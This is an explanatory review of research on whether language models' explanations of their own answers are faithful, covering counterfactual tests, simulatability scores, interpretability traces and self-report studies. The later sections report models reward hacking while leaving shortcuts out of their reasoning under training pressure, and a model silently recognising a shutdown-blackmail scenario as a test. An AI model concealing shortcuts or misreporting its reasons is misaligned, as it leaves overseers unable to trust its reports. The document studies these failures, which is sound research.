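A tester can easily apply the but-for test to a language model by changing the fact that the model cited and sending the edited prompt in a new conversation, where the model has no memory of its first answer. This is close to replaying the original decision with one fact changed. A passenger can't do that to find out whether her car would still have stopped without pedestrians on the crossing.

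In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short animation script with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the two numbers were renamed "a" and "b" and the arithmetic was unchanged, it made only 1 error in 30 attempts. This is good evidence that Gemma made the mistake because of the names.

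Another AI system worked out that explanation by trying different edits. To test a reason the model itself gives, a tester also has to compare the edit's effect with that reason. The stated reason may include something that makes no difference, or leave out something that does. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates the second fault with a hypothetical case. A model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it calls this generous. A tester inserts the word "secretly", and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. If its new explanation still describes a generous colleague and doesn't mention the secrecy, the explanation is unfaithful. This definition is easy to apply, but it covers only the factors that testers think of inserting, and it doesn't explain why the model called the first version generous.

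### Supplying the missing fact

When a model gives a missing fact as its reason for rejecting an option, the obvious test is to add that fact to the option's profile. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on small open models. The models chose among several candidate answers, each with a short profile, then named one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked.

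Even before any editing, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, whatever led to the choice, because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. Asking models for reasons also produced many of them. In a pilot, models volunteered a reason of this kind for 21 per cent of questions and gave one for 73 per cent when asked, while their accuracy stayed at about 68 per cent.

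One of the questions was whether the director of *The Hole*, a 1960 film, died later than the director of *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had six films to choose from and picked *Nootrukku Nooru*, the only one of the six named in the question. In its explanation, it ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added one sentence at a time and asked again. The relevant sentence, taken from another film's profile, gave 2010 as the year the director died. This was false of *The Hole in the Wall*, but the model's only stated objection was that the profile didn't mention a death. The irrelevant sentence, also from elsewhere in the dataset, described the film as a season of a Chilean sports league. The list also included *The Subterraneans*, which the model hadn't mentioned.

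| Sentence added | Profile edited | Model's new choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Irrelevant | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Irrelevant | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Adding the missing fact to the profile the model had complained about was the only edit that changed its choice. The model then cited the new sentence as its reason. So its original reason passes the test here, although it was a strange one. A better reason to rule out *The Hole in the Wall* would have been that the question wasn't about it.

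A second measurement on the same question gave a less clear result. Rastogi also measured the probability the model gave to *The Hole in the Wall* when it had to answer with a single letter. This was 5.5 per cent before any edit, 7.9 per cent with the date of death and 8.9 per cent with the irrelevant sentence.

The largest of Rastogi's three runs had three parts. The table counts the questions on which the model switched to the film or person it had rejected when one of the two sentences was added to that option's profile, but not when the other was.

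| Part | Only the missing fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked | Odds ratio | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| B: three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| C: the models from Part A, six options | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.15 |

The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two sentences worked equally well, corrected for Rastogi's twelve comparisons. Only Part A's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Part B didn't replicate the result, but with only 16 informative questions, it could easily have missed an effect of the same size. Even in Part A, the count for the missing fact was only 18 higher, out of about 380 questions.

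The strongest effect came from which option a sentence was added to, regardless of what the sentence said. In Part C, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence either to the option the model had rejected by name or to one it hadn't mentioned. On 36 questions, the model switched to the option with the added sentence only when it was the rejected one, and on 9 only when it was the unmentioned one (corrected p = 0.0008). The rejected option is often the model's second choice, so a small change may be enough to make the model switch to it. A tester who added only missing facts, with no irrelevant sentences for comparison, would have mistaken some of this effect for evidence that the stated reasons mattered.

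It is also hard to know what a model with a true reason should do after the edit. If the new sentence had said that the director died in 1930, it would have answered the complaint just as well, but the model should still have preferred a film whose director died later. So a model may keep its choice even if its reason was true, and it may switch because of something else about the sentence, such as how awkwardly it fits the profile. When Rastogi looked only at the one-third of questions where the two sentences fitted about equally well, the effect in Part A was weaker and no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

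### Predicting the next answer

We can also test a stated reason by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model says that a patient's age made it suspect heart disease, we'd expect a different answer for a much younger patient. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, the questions in each pair described real or realistic cases that differed in at most two features.

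A second model, the predictor, saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question. It guessed how the tested model would answer the second question, once without seeing the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

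The denominator is the share of guesses that were wrong without the explanation, so NSG is the fraction of that gap that the explanation closes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them:

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 ÷ 0.2750 ≈ 0.35

The predictors made 275 mistakes per 1,000 guesses without the explanations and about 180 with them. An NSG of 1, or 100 per cent, would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions worse. The scores ranged from 11 per cent for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

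One pair of questions shows how an explanation can help people or models predict an AI's answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet emphasised that her job was junior and badly paid for someone of her age and education. In the second question, she had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got a model's second answer right when they had read that model's own explanation, and wrong when they had read the other model's.

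The source of the explanation usually mattered much less. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points in the other four families. The researchers infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the drop was consistent enough to support that. But explanations from models that had no part in the decision still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, so the predictors apparently learned mostly about how models in general approach such questions.

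In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", though the predictors might have got some of the same questions wrong without them. Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6 per cent. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30 per cent, so predictors would have been more accurate without that model's explanations of its moral choices.

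### A dilemma with the genders swapped

One of the dilemmas involves a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same mix of occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead. Its stated reasons were that staying on course is generally better than swerving, and that cars should protect pedestrians even when they cross illegally. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* summarises this as a principle of "not taking active measures", although in the full transcripts those words come from Claude Opus 4.5, which made the same choice for similar reasons.

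The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing ahead would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. Both models chose to swerve. Everything GPT-5.2 had said about swerving and pedestrians still applied, so those reasons can't have been enough to determine its choice.

It doesn't follow that they had no influence. The table compares three rules the model might have been following and includes a third dilemma that would help tell them apart.

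| Who dies | Model's choice | "Never swerve" | "Spare the women, and if that doesn't decide it, don't swerve" | "Spare the women, and otherwise pick at random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men if it continues, women if it swerves | continue | continue | continue | continue |
| Women if it continues, men if it swerves | swerve | continue | swerve | swerve |
| Men either way | not reported | continue | continue | either |

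The swap rules out "never swerve", the rule the explanation suggests. Under the second rule, the model does disfavor swerving, but this doesn't affect its choice in the first dilemma because it has already decided by gender. "I continued because swerving is worse" would then be like saying that the Chancellor taxed sugary drinks to reduce obesity when she did it to help her husband's company.

Each model answered each question only once in this study, so the swerve could also have been chance. If GPT-5.2 chose at random, it would continue in the first dilemma and swerve in the second a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same pair of choices, which makes chance less likely, but the researchers picked this example from many pairs.

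In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it was choosing "arbitrarily", only because it had to choose, and that gender should be irrelevant. To check this, a tester would have to ask the same question many times, but the researchers' calculation of NSG doesn't include such repetition.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

People can also ask a model directly what would have changed its answer. Ana's lender could tell her, "We would have approved you if you had earned 55,000." That is true, since her score would have been 11 − 6 + 1 = 6. The same statement with 45,000 would be false, because she would have scored only 4. With 200,000 it would be true, but she would learn little from it about how much she needed to earn.

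In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) call a model's statement that a certain change would reverse its answer "valid" if the change does reverse it, and "minimal" if no smaller change would. In a blog post with the same title, Mayne gives the example of a patient with a blood pressure of 135 whom a model considers at high risk. If the model's answer changes at 110, then "if it were 80" is valid, but a doctor learns much less from it than from "if it were 110".

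To find the smallest change, the researchers used questions simple enough for them to try every possible input. One was whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, given only age and education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible people. The researchers asked each of seven models about all of them, then asked the model how each person would have to differ for its answer to change. They did the same with house prices and heart disease.

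When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave a valid one. On the income questions, an average of 97 per cent were valid. But most of the changes were far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house the dataset allowed in 46 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income questions fell to 36 per cent, because the models suggested changes that were too small. Across all the datasets, the models found the smallest change 3 per cent of the time when asked for any change that worked, and 15 per cent of the time when asked for the smallest.

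These are some of the clearest cases of a self-explanation being false. The statement "I would have answered differently if she had been 40" is a claim about the model's own behaviour, and anyone can check it by asking the model about a woman of 40. Given a house and four alternatives, o3 picked the closest one every time, but it found the smallest change that worked in at most 26 per cent of cases on any dataset, so difficulty measuring the size of a change doesn't fully explain the failures. The researchers also read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning. The model never tried to predict its own answers, and it often wrote as though some other system were making the decision. Telling it to predict itself raised its validity on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent.

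Those models are now old, and newer results are more encouraging in some respects. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that larger models were better at reversing their own verdicts. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4 per cent of the time and the largest 89 per cent, averaged over three ways of asking. However, a model can turn a negative review into a positive one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", even if it can't identify how much praise would be enough. The study measured how much of the original text survived, but it couldn't search every possible text for the smallest edit. So the two studies are compatible. Large models seem able to edit a text in the right direction, and the 2025 study tested whether they can identify how large the edit must be.

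The prompting method also affected how convincing the edits looked. When models first had to list the words behind their verdict and then change only those, their edits usually overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked as important, but were not consistently better at reversing the verdict. Judging these explanations by how human they look could therefore lead someone to pick the wrong method.

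Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own earlier answers and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed them. After training on thousands of edits with known results, the models were much better at predicting this, including on prompts from a source they hadn't seen in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

### Whether explanations help people

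The predictors in these studies are mostly language models, but the explanations are supposed to help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question after they had seen its answer to a related one. The participants were right 61.4 per cent of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4 per cent with it. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

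So people became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the next question, and could mislead them when it was persuasive but about something else. The researchers give an example of how an explanation can turn a correct guess into a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

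Language models gained far more from the explanations. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Because NSG comes entirely from language models, a good score is weak evidence that a customer like Lucie would understand her bank's software any better.

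The timing of the explanation may also matter. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three small models on questions about short passages, with GPT-5 mini as the predictor. Explanations written after answering improved its predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before answering improved them by 18 to 24 points. The earlier study found no such advantage for step-by-step reasoning, so the advantage may depend on the task.

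Much of that larger gain came from information about the passage. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor correctly guessed that the model would decline to answer. That fact would help predict how any careful reader would respond. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24 points and predictions about the other two models by an average of 18 points.

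### Random variation between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that tests like these are unreliable for language models, partly because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model approves a certain applicant 60 per cent of the time. If a tester sends the same prompt twice, the two answers will differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A tester who edits the applicant's income between the two runs could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of income.

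Models are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, so even removing a comma can change an answer. And an edited text may be odd enough to make a model behave unusually, for example by refusing to answer. Rastogi's strongest result supports this part of the objection, since an irrelevant sentence changed choices simply because of where it appeared.

Chance is the easiest of these problems to deal with. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times, and a fall from 26 mistakes to 1 is far too large to be luck. Rastogi removed the randomness by having the models always pick the most probable next token. When the prompt stayed the same, the models repeated their choice in all 1,264 cases. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, with random sampling switched on. Of the changes that the model had wrongly said would reverse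 its answer, 91.4 per cent still did not reverse it in any of the wordings.

Researchers can also estimate how much of a low score is due to chance. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeated the questions for two models and calculated the best NSG a predictor could achieve if it always knew the model's most common answer to each question.

| Model | Actual NSG | Highest possible NSG | Share of the shortfall due to chance |
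|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | about a third |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | about a seventh |

So the objection is a good reason to distrust a single pair of answers, such as GPT-5.2's two choices about the car, but chance doesn't explain most of the failures.

Invented cases can be impossible, like a cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses pairs of cases from existing data. But these pairs often differ in two ways. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and said this was mainly because she was an executive. It predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job did not. Its explanation of the first prediction mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that mattered, but we can't tell from this pair which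 of the two it was.

### Good predictions and single cases

Even without these problems, a true explanation can lead to bad predictions. Suppose the lender refused Ana because she missed two payments, but approved Ben, who also missed two. A predictor who learns why Ana was refused will probably guess that the lender refused Ben as well. That wrong guess would count against the explanation in an NSG test, even though the missed payments did make the difference to Ana's refusal.

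A false explanation can also lead to good predictions if, for example, it cites age when a network uses ethnicity and the two are correlated. Something similar may explain why the explanations borrowed from other models helped predictors nearly as much as a model's own explanations did, even though they described those other models' decisions.

Karvonen and colleagues treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test. Their experiments measure how a change to the prompt affects how often a behaviour occurs. In the randomNum example, Gemma made the mistake 26 times in 30 with the original names and once in 30 with the new ones. At those rates, at most one in 26 of its mistakes with the original names would have happened with the new names too, so "because of the names" is almost certainly true of any one of them.

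Most cases are less clear. The researchers count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. A fall from 90 to 40 per cent would qualify, but up to four in nine of the original mistakes might have happened without the cited factor. A user who saw only one of those mistakes would know that the factor usually matters, but not whether it mattered that time.

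## Whether models' reports match what happens inside them

Renaming the variables in a script can show that the names led Gemma to its mistake, but not what steps Gemma went through. To check a claim about steps, researchers have to look inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, performs tasks such as adding 36 and 59.

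### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku works on the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it has memorised that such sums end in 5. The model then combines the two results and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

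When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They also traced how Haiku produced the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths as when it was given only the sum, so it hadn't switched to the school method.

Nobody can read such paths directly from the network, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku using 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than Haiku's own neurons. They mapped which features influenced which, then changed features in Haiku to test the map. One test used a citation to the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 came out in 1995. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active here, because the model was in effect adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed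 from 1995 to 1998.

That is good evidence that Haiku looks up the last digit. The evidence that it doesn't carry is weaker, because the model may perform a step that the map misses. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying map for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those maps cover a small fraction of what the model does. Still, the two paths account for the answer, and nothing in them corresponds to carrying.

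The two methods should also produce different errors. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry will answer 85, which is 10 too low, but won't make that mistake with 32 + 54 because there is nothing to carry. A system that attaches an exact last digit to a rough estimate could be off by 10 in either direction, on either sum. A tester could check a model's mistakes for these patterns without examining its internals.

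### Whether "I carried the 1" is false

"How did you get that?" can be a request for the steps that produced the answer, or for working that shows the answer is right. A teacher who asks a pupil often wants the working. Haiku's reply is a good answer to that request, since its arithmetic is correct and leads to 95. On van Fraassen's theory, the reply might then be a true answer to a question about justification without answering a question about what happened in the model.

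This defence is difficult because "I carried the 1" is a claim about what the speaker did, not just a step in a proof that anyone can follow, like "carry the 1". Even Freitag treats first-person statements about the past as explanations. So if Haiku didn't carry, its sentence is partly false, even though the justification is sound. The part about adding the ones is closer to the truth, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9.

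"I carried the 1" will mislead a user who wants to know where the model is likely to make mistakes, even if people normally use the phrase to present their working and nobody takes it literally. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right. A network may have several equally good descriptions, but that supports the reply only if one of them includes carrying.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the reply and the process differ. The model may learn to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do sums internally without any such examples. If so, it would probably report carrying the 1 whatever method it had used. That report would be true if the model did carry the 1, but it would still be unreliable, because reliability depends on how often reports produced in the same way are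 true. Similarly, a clerk who tells every applicant that missed payments were the reason is right about Ana only by luck.

Haiku's stated reasons sometimes match its inner steps. In another case, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances and said that her symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared anywhere in the text. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about a decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis that it had also represented. So "because this looks like preeclampsia" was true of a step inside the model as well as of the prompt.

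The model's written calculations vary in the same way. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, consistent with its written steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. The researchers picked these cases because their tools worked on them, so the cases don't show how often the model's reports are true.

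### Weights that the models never saw

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured accuracy over hundreds of reports. They set up 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. A character chose whichever option had the higher score:

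score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each a is the option's value on one attribute, adjusted to a common scale, and each w is the weight on that attribute. The formula has the same form as the one Ana's lender uses, but nobody had a reason for choosing these weights.

The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices for the same characters, and the researchers worked out from those choices which weights the models were using. Those weights had a correlation with the intended ones of .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the training had mostly worked.

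Next they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They also tried training the models to report, by giving a model the correct weights for half of the characters and testing it on the other half, then swapping the halves. In a last experiment, the models made choices for 100 new characters for whom nobody had trained in any weights, such as choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean.

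| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, before training in reporting | .54 | .50 |
| Trained-in weights, after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Weights for new characters, before training in reporting | .46 | .40 |
| Weights for new characters, after training in reporting | .71 | .70 |

The design rules out some mundane explanations for the first row. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the models couldn't guess the weights by common sense. The models never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation, so they couldn't infer the weights from their choices. If the reports had come from general knowledge the models already had, the original models should have done about as well without the training, but their reports correlated only .10 and −.01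 with the weights that the trained models used.

The third row doesn't involve random weights, so a general idea of what Jean Valjean would like could guide both the choice and the report. That makes .46 and .40 weaker evidence that the models have special knowledge of themselves. The improvement in the fourth row is harder to dismiss, because correct reports about random weights can't have taught a model which cereals Valjean would like. But some of the improvement may come from learning how to fill in such a report, for instance that a weight can be negative.

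If the reported and actual weights both followed a normal distribution around zero, which is only roughly right here, a correlation of .54 would mean that the model reports the correct direction (whether high ceilings count for or against a condo) about two times in three. With a correlation of .75, it would be right about three times in four. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights is about .80, so the trained models come close to the best human result. A single report could still easily get the direction wrong.

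Patterns in the models' choices are enough to make these reports true, although the paper's subtitle mentions "complex internal processes". The researchers estimated the weights entirely from those choices, so any two networks that made the same choices would get the same weights, however they worked inside. "I count high ceilings against a condo" can therefore be true of a network that never adds up five weighted numbers. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 was riskier, because no pattern in its answers would be enough to make it true.

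### Accuracy without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect, by which they mean giving accurate information about their own operations that must come from access to those operations. The reports could instead be a side effect of the training on choices. While a model was learning to pick condos with low ceilings for Macbeth, it may also have learned to say that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. Its reports would then match its choices without introspection, because it learned both from the same examples.

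Where a report comes from makes no difference to whether it is true. If high ceilings do make the model less likely to choose a condo, its statement that they do is correct. But the source affects how far anyone can rely on the reports in new situations. Suppose engineers adjust the model so that ceilings no longer affect its choices. A model with access to its own operations should change its report, while one with separate habits for choosing and reporting might go on describing the old preference. A tester could make such an adjustment and see whether the reports change too.

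### Whether a model explains itself best

If models have special access to themselves, a model should learn to explain itself better than another equally capable model can learn to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026, first released November 2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model, trained several explainers on some of the results, and had the explainers predict the rest.

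Their simplest experiment is the but-for test. The model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with something like "Hint: B", and the researchers remove the hint to see whether the answer changes. An explainer has to predict whether it will change and to what, so it is in effect judging the claim "it answered B because of the hint". In a second experiment, the researchers replace part of the network's internal activity as the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict the result. The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions about Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

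| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing inner activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The last row is the most direct evidence here of false reports. The researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. So in most of the cases where removing the hint changed its answer, the model had implied that the hint made no difference. After training, it was right about five times in six. Each prediction can be checked against its own experiment, so we can identify which reports were false, which we can't do from a correlation over hundreds of weights.

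The first two rows suggest that Qwen has an advantage in explaining Qwen, but a third experiment makes the advantage look less specific to a model explaining itself. Explainers described the kinds of text that activate particular features in Llama-3.1-8B, and another model scored each description out of 100 for similarity to a reference description. The same table shows how well the explainers did with whole patterns of activation, which they hadn't seen in training.

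| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Single features | Whole patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a version trained to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a much larger model), best version | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The predecessor did as well as the model itself, while a model nearly nine times the size did worse. Li and colleagues think this is because an explainer does better the more its activations resemble those of the model it explains. If so, a closely related model would have nearly the same access as the model itself. This differs from what people usually mean by introspection, since one person can't report another's reasons by having a similar brain.

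The researchers left the original Qwen as it was and trained a copy to explain it. They acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, because training changes the copy. When the copy predicts that the hint decided the answer, its prediction is about the original model. The prediction can be true, but it is not the first-person statement "I answered B because of the hint". Li and colleagues also say that people should always check such explanations with experiments in high-stakes cases, which is sensible when one in six is wrong.

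### A reset that resets nothing

Models also report on their own state and may cite it as a reason, as in "I stopped trying because I was stuck". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, from March 2026, tested whether such reports change when only the wording around the model changes. Four models had to submit data to a program that rejected every submission, with a new error message each time. With every action, each model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1 to 7.

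In one version of the experiment, the models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their "internal processing state". Its description recommended it for a model that noticed strain or resistance, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In another version, the extra tool was a neutral check of the system's status. The table shows how much the average rating changed between using a tool and the next action.

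| Model | After the "reset" | After the status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

In one case, Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a 3, though its task was still impossible. The difference between the two tools was clear for Opus and Gemini, borderline for Grok and not significant for GPT-5.1, which had given low ratings to begin with.

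Part of the drop may have happened without the reset, because the description invites models to use it when strain is high, and a high rating is likely to fall a little anyway. The status check had no such invitation, so it isn't a perfect comparison. But the tendency of high ratings to fall can't easily explain why discomfort also rose less over the whole session when the models had the reset. Grok's average rating rose by 1.26 points from the early actions to the late ones with the reset, and by 2.78 points without it.

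The task stayed the same, but the model's state may have changed. The paper compares the reset to a placebo. Patients who take a sugar pill and report less pain may really be in less pain, and reading about a reset may really have changed something in the model, which it then reported correctly. If "frustrated" describes some state of the network, we can't tell from the experiment whether the reports were true. The experiment does show that they are unreliable evidence of how the work is going.

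A further version of the experiment makes the placebo reading less plausible. The models were told to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding, and to ignore the tools' statements about strain. By that standard, the correct change after a reset is zero, whatever happened inside the model. Grok's ratings still fell by 1.12 points and Gemini's by 2.41, although the Gemini figure is imprecise, so both models' ratings were wrong by the standard they had been given. Opus never used the reset, so it could not make this mistake, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge.

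### Training a model not to mention its shortcuts

Training can also change what a model reports without improving what it does. Models rewarded for output that scores well sometimes find a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions.

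Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During the run, hacking-related words became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

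To see what this means for someone reading the reasoning, suppose that at the start half of the model's solutions took a shortcut, and that the 26 per cent increase was an increase in shortcuts. The starting share of a half is invented, but the rest follows from Google's figures.

| Out of 100 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | 44 | 40 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 6 | 23 |
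| No shortcut | 50 | 37 |
| Chance of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none | 10% | 38% |

On these assumptions, the model admitted to only about a tenth fewer shortcuts, although its use of hacking words fell by 61 per cent. It must have used fewer or milder words for many of the shortcuts it still mentioned. The bigger change is in the last row, where the model's silence about shortcuts became much weaker evidence that it had done the job properly.

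A model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still write only true sentences about the rest of the work. The reasoning becomes false only if the model also gives a reason that the shortcut rules out, such as "the code passes because it handles every case". So Google's figures measure reliability and don't show how many of the model's statements were untrue.

Training can also make a model's reports more accurate. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first trained a model to admit the influence of hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. By the end, the model mentioned the influence of the hints 94 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88 per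 cent for a model that skipped the first stage.

That is a large improvement, but the measure counts only the cases where a model exploits a hint without saying so. A model that attributed every answer to the hint would make no errors of this kind, but its explanation would be false whenever it would have given the same answer without the hint. To find those false explanations, testers would need to remove the hints one at a time, as Li and colleagues did.

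### A refusal during a test

When a model explains an action, it sometimes leaves out a consideration that might have been its real reason. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In a fictional situation, the model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It refused and gave an ethical justification, and its written reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test. Anthropic then used a new method to turn the model's activations into English, and the results included the phrase "safety evaluation context".

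The method uses one network to describe a pattern of activation in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. Anthropic trains the two together so that the rebuilt pattern matches the original. A good match shows that the description contains information about the pattern, but some of its words may still be wrong. The descriptions therefore need checking, much as the model's own reports do. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method found signs more than 5 per cent of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, while in most of them the model almost never said so.

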